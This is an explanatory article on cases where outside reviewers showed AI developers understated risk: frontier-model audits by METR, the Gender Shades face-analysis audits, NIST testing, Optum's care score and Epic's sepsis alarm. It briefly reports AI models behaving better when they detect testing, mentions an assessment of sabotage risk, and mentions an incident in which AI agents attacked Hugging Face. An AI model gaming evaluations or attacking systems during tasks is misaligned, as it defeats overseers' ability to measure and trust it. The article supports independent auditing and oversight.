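# When independent reviewers showed that AI developers had underestimated risk, and what followed

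## What counts as a case, and the terms needed

Outside reviewers have repeatedly found that AI developers understated the dangers of their products or claimed more certainty than their evidence allowed. Companies and regulators have sometimes, but not reliably, acted on these findings.

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that builds an AI system. The system may guess the sex of a person in a photograph, warn hospital staff that a patient is developing sepsis, help to steer a car, or answer questions in a chat window. A risk claim is a developer's public statement about how likely or how severe harm from its system is, or about how well a safeguard works. Examples are "this feature reduces crashes" and "our filter stops requests for help with weapons". An independent reviewer is a person or body outside the developer who forms and states their own judgement. How independent a reviewer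 is depends on who pays them, how much the developer lets them see, and who decides what they may publish.

### Why most of the evidence comes from the developers

Chatbot subscribers can question only the finished product, with its filters on. They have no record of how the company trained the model and no access to the models it keeps for its own use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for a formal system of outside audits, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that outside reviewers may be free of developers' conflict of interest but often lack their access. Most outside assessments, they write, rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Companies that grant more access usually do so under one-off contracts, and they can influence the timing and scope of the work and what the reviewers publish.

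The conflict of interest can exist without bad faith. A company that wants to release a model by a certain date will pressure its safety staff to test less or sign off early, and the staff may share their colleagues' optimism.

There are decent reasons for some of the secrecy. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave two in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026): some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. A description of how to get round a filter endangers the public, whereas a figure for computing power mostly helps competitors, though Anthropic argues that helping competitors go faster also adds to the danger. When a paragraph is blacked out, readers usually have to take the company's word for which reason applies.

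In November 2026, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that most research happens inside the leading laboratories, so outsiders and policy makers struggle to judge how fast it is moving (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

### The documents in which developers make their claims

In the older cases, AI companies did not yet have standard documents for describing risk, and they made their claims in sales material, technical papers and public statements. Developers of large general-purpose models now make most of their risk claims in a few related types of document.

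A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and their results. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that system cards often include little about how the developer arrived at those results.

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when they appear. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the idea.

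A threshold is the level of capability at which a framework calls for stronger precautions. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* places one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Another concerns AI that speeds up AI research. One way to reach it is for AI progress to run at double its former rate, with the automation of research plausibly causing much of the doubling. Anthropic defines "double" as two years of ordinary progress in one year. Such progress compounds, so if an ordinary year multiplies a developer's effective resources by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies them by 9 × 9, or 81.

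Thresholds grew out of the argument, set out in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, that a model is safe to release if it cannot do dangerous things. A poor score on a biology test was enough to show this, but the argument weakened as scores rose. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 per cent on a test of correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79 per cent for human experts with internet access. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer use the score to show that it is safe, and has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold or that the test does not measure what matters.

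That argument calls for more judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

A risk report is a developer's periodic written argument about the risk from all its models, including some that it has not released. Anthropic's policy commits the company to one every three to six months. In a risk report, the developer has to assess capabilities, possible routes to harm and safeguards together, say how much risk remains, and explain why the benefits justify it, whereas a system card mainly describes one model's tests. Anthropic may redact parts of the public version, but promises to disclose each redaction and to try to give a brief reason. It must obtain an outside review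 when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions would stop a reader from judging the conclusion. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so its duty to obtain a review depends partly on a claim that the review would check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's governance, can partly remedy this by requesting a review anyway.

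### What an outsider can do

Outside reviewers can reanalyse the developer's evidence, re-test the system, or investigate from inside the company.

Reanalysis means re-examining the data or argument behind the developer's own claim. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did this in its 2026 review of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research. Because the reviewers use the developer's own evidence, the developer cannot reply that they tested the wrong version or asked strange questions, and the dispute narrows to whether the conclusion follows. But reanalysis is limited by what the developer tested. If the developer never ran the test that would have exposed a danger, reviewers can show only that evidence is missing.

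In a re-test, outsiders make a new measurement of the same system with their own data. If the product is on sale, they may not need permission, and other researchers can repeat the work. A re-test can therefore find a danger that the developer's chosen tests were likely to miss. It cannot easily establish how the system behaves in other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from results about behavior outside the specific settings of the test. Models also increasingly detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

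Reviewers who test a model before its release also tend to have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model but received four. A voluntary standard among evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A serious danger found in a rushed test is still informative, but finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, because reviewers might have found something with more time.

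An investigation from inside the company uses records that the public never sees, such as logs, internal messages and interviews with staff. This is usually the only way to establish what happened in an incident and how far it spread. METR's *Featured Research* includes an August 2026 investigation of this kind into how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) came to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Reviewers can also use this access when there has been no incident. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead of checking a report written by one of the companies.

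Even a thorough investigation of one incident cannot establish how often such incidents occur. The public also has to take more on trust from an investigation than from a re-test. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

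Companies have begun to give outside reviewers inside access as a standing arrangement. An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026 and with METR in October. More access does not always bring more independence. NPR reported that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools, which the two companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address.

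### Which episodes count, and how to grade what followed

An episode counts as a case when it has a developer's risk claim, an outside finding that the risk was larger or less well established than the developer claimed, and an aftermath traceable in public records. General warnings about AI do not qualify because they do not contradict a particular claim.

The words "less well established" matter because an outsider can accept a developer's conclusion and still find its support too thin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) suggests that disputes often take this form because companies do not make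 structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. Reviewers then spend much of their effort working out what the claim was and what would count against it.

Claims about safeguards qualify because a company that wrongly says it has fixed a fault has understated the risk to users. Claims about the scale of an incident qualify for the same reason, such as when a company reports a handful of affected accounts and an investigator finds hundreds.

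A change that came after a review may have had another cause, so each outcome gets one of three grades. The effect is *acknowledged* if a company or regulator named the review as a reason for what it did. It is *possible* if the action followed the review but had other plausible causes, such as a lawsuit, bad publicity or a new law. There is *no visible effect* if the public record contains only a denial or no response, though something may have changed in private. One review can receive different grades for different actions. For example, a regulator may cite it in an order while the company changes its product without giving a reason.

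An acknowledgement is good evidence, but not proof, that outsiders influenced a company's decision. A company may credit them for a decision it had already made because doing so looks responsible, or avoid mentioning them because its lawyers fear this would be treated as an admission.

### Error rates and confidence intervals

Many of the disputes are about how often a system makes mistakes and how sure anyone can be of the number. Suppose a developer says its filter misses no more than 5 per cent of dangerous requests. Reviewers send it 100 dangerous requests and 900 harmless ones. The filter lets through 20 of the dangerous requests, which are false negatives. It also blocks 45 of the harmless requests, which are false positives, or false alarms. The false negative rate is 20 per cent (20 of 100) and the false positive rate is 5 per cent (45 of 900).

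The reviewers tried only 100 of the many possible dangerous requests, so the figure of 20 per cent depends partly on chance. A confidence interval is the range of values compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95 per cent. If the reviewers repeated the exercise many times with fresh requests and calculated a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true rate. Here the interval runs from about 13 to 29 per cent. The developer's 5 per cent lies well outside it, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the reviewers had sent only 10 dangerous requests and 2 had got through, the rate would again be 20 per cent, but the interval would run from about 3 to 56 per cent and the developer's claim could still be true.

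False alarms make up a larger share of blocked requests when dangerous requests are rarer. In the test, one request in ten was dangerous. If the figure in daily use is one in a thousand, then at the same error rates, out of a million requests the filter will catch 800 dangerous ones and block almost 50,000 harmless ones. Only about one blocked request in 63 will be dangerous, and whoever reviews them will soon stop paying attention.

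An interval can also be too wide to answer the important question. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The whole interval lies above 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the speed-up. But the interval includes 2, the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, so the estimate cannot settle whether the rate had doubled. Intervals of this kind also don't account for benchmarks that measure the wrong thing, and more data would narrow the interval without fixing that problem.

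### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

People remember reviews that embarrassed someone. Reviews that agree with the developer get less attention. For example, METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low, though not negligible, and agreed with it. Reviews that everyone ignored are also easy to miss, because no recall, fine or apology leads anyone back to them.

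Some of the most useful reviews may leave almost no public record. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the British and American governments' AI institutes found safety problems before release, and the developers then fixed them. The reviewers found these problems before the developers had made a false claim, so the public never saw one. Other findings may be softened or never published if the developer has a say over publication.

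These cases can show that developers have understated risk and how outsiders caught it, but not how often this happens. Finding that out would require counting all the reviews, including unpublished ones and those that found nothing wrong.

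## Face analysis software: the Gender Shades audits, 2018 to 2020

By 2017, several technology companies were selling software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Other businesses used it through an API, an interface that let their programs send a picture and get back a label, "male" or "female". In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three of these products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the test but accounted for well over half of the mistakes.

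Joy Buolamwini was a researcher at MIT. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's product was among those tested and scored best. Her link to Microsoft matters less because others could check the result. Anyone could buy the products, the photographs showed public figures, and the paper gave enough detail to rebuild the test.

### What the companies said about accuracy

Microsoft, IBM and Face++ published no results on a standard test and did not describe the photographs used to train their software. Microsoft warned in its documentation that its service "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its terms of use. IBM and Face++ said that their products used deep learning, in which software learns from large numbers of examples.

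These were weak claims about risk. A buyer might infer that a finished product on sale worked on people in general, but no company had said so in writing. Amazon made firmer claims a year later, when it came under review.

Overall accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem. The three products labelled between 87.9 and 93.7 per cent of the faces in Buolamwini and Gebru's photographs correctly, and a company could have used such a figure to argue that its product was ready for the market. The usual test collections would probably have produced even higher figures, because they contained few of the people the software tended to misclassify. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two of these collections. In IJB-A, a US government collection, 79.6 per cent of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4 per cent were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a collection made for testing gender classifiers,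 the figures were 86.2 and 7.4 per cent.

### How the audit worked

The researchers gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament so that every group would include enough people. They chose six countries where women held a large share of the seats: Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa for darker skin, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden for lighter skin. Official portraits are easy for software to analyze because the sitters face the camera in decent light, so error rates on ordinary snapshots would probably be higher.

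Three people, including the two researchers, then labelled each portrait. They inferred each person's sex from the name, title and appearance in the photograph, and used only "male" and "female" because the products offered no other categories. For skin they used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk, and which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). A dermatologist gave the definitive skin labels. The researchers grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so that an error of one step would rarely put someone in the wrong group.

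In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through the three products and compared the answers with their labels. The table gives the percentage of each group that the software labelled with the wrong sex.

| Error rate, 2017 (%) | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
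| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which ordinarily means something else. The Microsoft and IBM figures add up only if it is the share of faces misclassified.)

IBM's software misclassified more than a third of the darker-skinned women and about one in 300 of the lighter-skinned men. This gap is too large to be due to chance. The collection held about 271 darker-skinned women, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for IBM's error rate on them is roughly 29 to 41 per cent. Microsoft's software made no mistakes on about 385 lighter-skinned men, which is compatible with a true error rate of at most about 1 per cent.

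Poorer photographs from the African parliaments were a more serious possible explanation. The European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform, so the software might have made more errors on darker-skinned people because their pictures were worse. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, whose parliament had supplied good photographs of people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's software still misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. The South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, which weakens the comparison a little, but the same pattern appeared in all three products.

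The audit did not establish why the software failed. Face++ did about as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so dark skin alone was a poor explanation. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin type might be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training photographs. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a later analysis in which skin type itself had minimal effect on the software's decisions. The cause matters to engineers trying to fix the software, but identifying it does not change the error rate for darker-skinned women.

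### How a small group disappears into an average

Suppose IBM had tested its product on 1,000 people in the same proportions as the IJB-A collection, with the error rates in the table. The software would have misclassified about 15 of 44 darker-skinned women, 19 of 160 darker-skinned men, 14 of 202 lighter-skinned women and 2 of 594 lighter-skinned men. That is about 50 mistakes in 1,000, so IBM could have advertised 95 per cent accuracy.

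If the software got every one of the 44 darker-skinned women wrong, the total would rise to about 79 mistakes and accuracy would fall only to 92 per cent, so a product that failed completely for one group would still look respectable. Fixing the fault would raise the overall score so little that a team judged on that score would gain more by working on something else.

### The follow-up audit

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the companies' names removed, and published it with the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after receiving the paper. Microsoft and Face++ took a little over six months.

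*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the new versions. It added Kairos, a small face recognition firm whose founder had responded publicly to the original findings, and Amazon, which was promoting its product, Rekognition, to police forces.

| Error rate (%) | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
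| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 |

Amazon's and Kairos's software made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. In August 2018, Amazon's software made mistakes on darker-skinned women about as often as IBM's and Face++'s had 15 months earlier.

Nobody measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving too, so they cannot quite serve as a control group to show that being named caused the other three companies to improve. IBM and Microsoft provide better evidence, because both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. The effect on the product is therefore *acknowledged* for those two companies and only *possible* for Face++, though the researchers looked only at English-language sources and could have missed a statement in Chinese.

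The companies could also have tuned their software to this one test. They did not have the researchers' collection, but they could have built a similar one from the paper's description. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) tested Amazon's and Microsoft's classifiers on a different collection, MORPH. Accuracy was again lowest for African-American women, so the gap had not closed everywhere.

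IBM's account of its repair also needed checking. The company reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while the outside researchers measured 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident, whereas the researchers had counted every answer, taking whichever label had the higher score. In the 2017 test, IBM's software had been least confident about darker-skinned women, so leaving out the doubtful answers would tend to remove the cases in dispute. Both figures can be correct, but a customer who uses every answer will get an error rate close to the second.

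To improve its data, IBM assembled a more varied collection of faces, Diversity in Faces, from photographs that users had posted on Flickr. The people in the photographs had not agreed to help train face recognition.

### Amazon's rebuttal

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, published a reply the day after the findings came out, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, disputing nearly everything in the research. Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at AWS, called the research misleading and its conclusions false.

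Wood's main objection was that the researchers had tested the wrong function. Rekognition offers facial analysis, which describes a face (smiling, bearded, male), and facial recognition, which judges whether two pictures show the same person. Police looking for a suspect need facial recognition, and Wood wrote that the two functions use different technology and training data. He was right that the error rate of one cannot be used as the error rate of the other. But Amazon also sold facial analysis, and Wood's objection gave no reason to think it worked.

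Wood also said he did not know what confidence setting the researchers had used. They had applied the same rule to every company, accepting the more likely label. Rekognition gives each answer a confidence score, and Amazon advised police to ignore any match below 99 per cent, but customers did not have to follow this advice. The sheriff's office in Washington County, a Rekognition customer, told a reporter, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," according to Biometric Update.

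The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning group, had already tested the recognition function in 2018 by comparing pictures of members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots. Amazon objected to the confidence setting of 80 per cent, since it could not say that the ACLU had chosen the wrong function. GeekWire quotes Wood's comparison with throwing away an oven because someone had set the temperature wrong.

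Finally, Wood said that the researchers had used an old version of the software, which Amazon had improved in November 2018. He described two tests of the new version. In the first, Amazon had classified more than 12,000 pictures, of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. This is a proper risk claim, and if the test was sound, Amazon had fixed the fault within months. However, Amazon published neither the pictures nor the error rates, and it grouped people by ethnicity rather than skin type, so nobody could compare the result with the audit's.

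In the second test, Amazon had compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and got no false matches at the 99 per cent setting. The post did not include the number of true matches the software had missed. A strict enough setting eliminates false matches in any system, but it also makes the system miss people it should find.

Buolamwini replied in a long post. Her first point, according to Biometric Update, was that even very accurate face software can be abused. Amazon's reply does not address this point, and a lower error rate would not either. In the spring of 2019, at least 25 AI researchers signed a letter asking Amazon to stop selling the technology to police. Metz and Singer report in *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology* that the signatories included experts at Google, Facebook and Microsoft and a recent winner of the Turing Award, computing's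 highest honour. The letter called Amazon's response to peer-reviewed findings "disappointing", according to Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition*.

### What NIST found

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, was better placed to settle the argument about recognition. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million government photographs of 8.49 million people.

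In face recognition, a false negative (a missed match) at a border gate usually means the traveller has to try again, whereas a false positive (a match between two different people) in a police search can lead police to arrest the wrong person. Grother and colleagues criticised earlier studies for reporting only one kind of error. In a dispute over criminal risk scores, researchers also disagreed about which kind of error matters most.

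False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. For example, a system that wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of Eastern Europeans might wrongly match one in 1,000 pairs of West Africans. False positive rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people, and two to five times as high for women as for men. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the make-up of the training data was part of the cause.

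Grother and colleagues wrote that the studies of gender classification had not tested face recognition, though people had widely cited them as evidence against it. Amazon had made the same point. But most of the recognition algorithms that Grother and colleagues tested did show differences between groups, so the critics' suspicion about recognition turned out to be broadly right, even though their evidence had come from a different task.

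A few developers, however, supplied algorithms for searching a database in which NIST could detect no difference in false positives between demographic groups, and one of these was among the most accurate it had ever tested. Defenders of the industry quickly cited these results. The notes to a brief by the Security Industry Association (2020) cite a Washington think tank's article titled "The Critics Were Wrong". The article's claim was about the best algorithms, and NIST's results lend it some support, but the performance of the best algorithms doesn't help a police force that has bought a worse one.

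NIST's study, the largest independent test of the technology, had no result for Amazon, which was selling Rekognition to police. Unlike Microsoft, Amazon had not submitted algorithms. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech* gives NIST's explanation that Amazon's cloud-based software did not work with the agency's testing procedures.

NIST's report also explains why better software may not solve the problem of a sheriff's office searching without a confidence threshold. Without one, the software always returns a fixed number of the closest faces, perhaps 50, whether or not the suspect is in the database. An officer must then judge whether any of them is the suspect, and studies of people doing this job have found both poor and widely varying performance.

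### The halts of June 2020

In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all withdrew or restricted their face recognition software within four days of each other. IBM left the face recognition business. Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition. Microsoft said it would not let police use its face recognition until a federal law regulated the technology.

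The timing suggests that the protests were the trigger. Amazon had kept selling to police after learning of the audit in January 2019, the experts' letter that spring and NIST's findings in December 2019. In its short announcement, Amazon mentioned giving Congress time to write rules but did not mention the audits. Microsoft's decision is even harder to explain by error rates. It had cut its error rate for darker-skinned women to 1.5 per cent by August 2018, so accuracy gave it less reason to stop in 2020 than in 2018.

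But the audits had helped to raise the demand. The protests were about policing in general and did not single out face recognition. By the time they began, shareholders had cited Gender Shades in asking Amazon to leave the police market, Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited it in letters to federal agencies, and Buolamwini (2019) had cited the follow-up audit in testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Letter from Top A.I. Experts* welcomed the researchers' letter as a "uniquely authoritative voice" in a campaign that consumers, shareholders and civil rights groups had already begun. That letter had asked Amazon for almost exactly what the company did 14 months later. Most likely, the audits supplied a reason and a specific request, and the protests made it harder to refuse. An effect of the audits on the halts is *possible*,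 but they would probably not have been enough alone.

Local laws fit the same account, except that some came before the protests. In 2019, San Francisco, Somerville and Oakland barred city departments from using face recognition, and California banned it in police body cameras for three years. These laws followed a wider campaign against police surveillance in which the audits were one argument among several, so here too the effect is *possible*. The audits had no part in the biometric privacy laws of Illinois (2008) and Texas (2009), which were passed years earlier.

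In 2021, Amazon extended its pause on police use of Rekognition without an end date. The pause did not cover other customers, and AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* still list face comparison and face search among the product's functions. California's ban on face recognition in body cameras lapsed at the start of 2023. By 2025, Congress had not passed the federal law that Microsoft was waiting for, so police use of the technology was left to differing state and city rules and to promises that the companies could withdraw.

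## Two hospital algorithms: a care-management score and a sepsis alarm

Hospital software is harder to check than the face analysis products, which anyone could buy and test on photographs of politicians. A tester also needs patients' records to see what happened to them. Researchers used hospital records to find faults in two widely used American products. One was a score from Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, for choosing which patients should get extra care. The other was an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records. Optum reproduced the researchers' result on its own data and worked with them on a repair. Epic disputed the finding about its alarm, but a year later it released a new model that dealt with several of the faults.

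### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra attention, such as a dedicated nurse. Places are limited, so organisers often use a commercial score to decide whom to consider. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* describes how this worked with Optum's Impact Pro. Patients who scored in the 97th percentile or above were automatically identified for enrolment. For those between the 55th and 96th percentiles, the decision depended partly on their doctor.

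In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital with their medical records (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*). At any given score, the Black patients were considerably sicker than the White patients. In the very high-risk group, they had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

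The software did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care about equally well for Black and White patients. But American health care spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, by about $1,800 a year according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The researchers suggested several causes, including discrimination by doctors and Black patients' distrust of the health system.

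Suppose a White patient with four chronic illnesses costs $10,000 a year and a Black patient with the same illnesses costs $8,200. An accurate prediction of cost will rank the Black patient lower. If each additional illness adds $1,800, the Black patient needs a fifth illness to get the same score.

Calculating the error rate for each group was enough to reveal the fault in the Gender Shades audits, but it would not have revealed the bias in the care-management score, which predicted costs accurately for Black and White patients alike. The researchers found the bias only because they compared the score with how ill patients were, which is what the hospitals cared about.

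This also makes it hard to say exactly what Optum had claimed. Hospitals used such scores to find patients with complex health needs, so the claim that mattered to them was that a higher score meant greater need. The study contradicted that claim, but not the narrower one Optum could defend, that a higher score meant higher spending.

### What changed when the target changed

Of the patients the software selected automatically, 17.7 per cent were Black. To estimate the share without the bias, the researchers compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it. They swapped the two whenever the Black patient was sicker, until no such swaps remained. The share of Black patients rose to 46.5 per cent.

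That figure, which newspapers repeated widely, comes from a calculation that used the patients' actual illnesses, whereas a real programme has to predict them. A second experiment is closer to what a developer could do. The researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up about 14 per cent of the top group when the model predicted total cost, and about 27 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. This choice of target, which an engineer makes and a buyer might never hear about, almost doubled the number of Black patients in line for help.

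The researchers then took their findings to Optum, which repeated the analysis on its national data. Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased* reports that, across nearly 3.7 million commercially insured patients, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This showed that the disparity was not limited to one hospital. The result is easier to believe because it went against Optum's interest, although outsiders could not inspect the data.

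Optum and the researchers also tried to repair the model by retraining it to predict a combination of health and cost. The excess fell to fewer than 8,000 conditions, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*. HealthExec and others reported this as an 84 per cent reduction in bias. But this was an experiment, and hospitals were still using the old score. According to the paper, the two sides had begun an unpaid collaboration and hoped to put the improvements into a future version. The study's effect on Optum's research is therefore *acknowledged*, but an effect on the product that hospitals bought is only *possible*.

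Optum had reasons to cooperate that other developers have lacked. The published study named neither the company nor the product, so Optum could help without first defending itself in public. The repair was also fairly easy, since it needed a different prediction target but no new data. Sendhil Mullainathan, the study's senior author, said in the interview carried by PBS that outsiders don't usually get to see such systems from the inside. But the researchers had the hospital's copy of the scores before they approached Optum, so the company could not prevent the study by refusing access.

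### The letter from New York

The company's name soon became public. On 25 October 2019, a day after the study came out, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to David Wichmann, the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group. They cited the study and complained that Impact Pro "significantly underestimates health needs for black patients". Fox 5 New York's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that the heads of the two departments called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not".

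New York regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not biased or stop using it. They cited a state law that forbids insurers to rely on a discriminatory algorithm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that UnitedHealth defended the product.

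It is hard to see how the company could have met the first demand in full, since Optum had already reproduced the disparity. At most, it could have argued about how the spending forecast was used. An insurer can unobjectionably use such a forecast to set a budget, but the regulators objected to using past spending to decide who gets care. New York's letter was the first step of an investigation and did not order anything. The study's effect on the decision to investigate is *acknowledged*.

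In December 2019, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden wrote to the agency that runs Medicare (the federal health insurance programme for older people), the Federal Trade Commission and five large insurers. They too cited the findings, and asked what each was doing about bias in health care algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*. The letters could not compel anyone to change a product.

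### The sepsis alarm and the area under the curve

Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, so hospitals want to detect it before a patient is obviously ill. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Every 15 minutes, the model calculated a score from 0 to 100 from each patient's electronic record, and the software alerted staff if the score passed a threshold the hospital had chosen.

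Epic told customers that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who will develop sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who won't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

The name comes from a graph that plots, for every possible alarm threshold, the share of patients with sepsis who are flagged against the share of other patients who are wrongly flagged. The points form a curve, and the area under it equals the chance just described.

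An AUC therefore measures how well a model ranks patients. A nurse cannot use it alone to predict how many alarms there will be or how many will be false, because those numbers also depend on the threshold and on how common sepsis is. For this reason, *Transforming sepsis management* argues that hospitals also need to know what share of cases the model catches and what share of its alarms are correct, at a threshold they would use.

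In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays in the University of Michigan's health system. They measured an AUC of 0.63, far below the range Epic had reported. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold of 6, which Epic's own guidance allowed, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 per cent. It raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, 18 per cent of the total, and only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis.

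The alarm often caught sepsis cases that doctors were already treating. Only 183 of the cases it caught, or 7 per cent of all the sepsis cases, were patients who had not received antibiotics in good time, for whom an alarm might have made a difference.

Epic objected that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and had left out the tuning that a hospital should do before it switches the alarm on. This is a fair point about the alarms, because a lower threshold would have caught more cases at Michigan but raised more false alarms, and a higher one would have done the reverse. But the objection does not apply to the AUC, which already takes account of every threshold. To rank patients better, a hospital would have had to change the weight that the model gave to each symptom and test result, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports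 that those weights were fixed in this version.

Epic could more reasonably have pointed to the differences between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of the first model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The highest matches the top of Epic's range. So Epic may have reported its own results correctly, and the mistake was to let customers expect the same results elsewhere.

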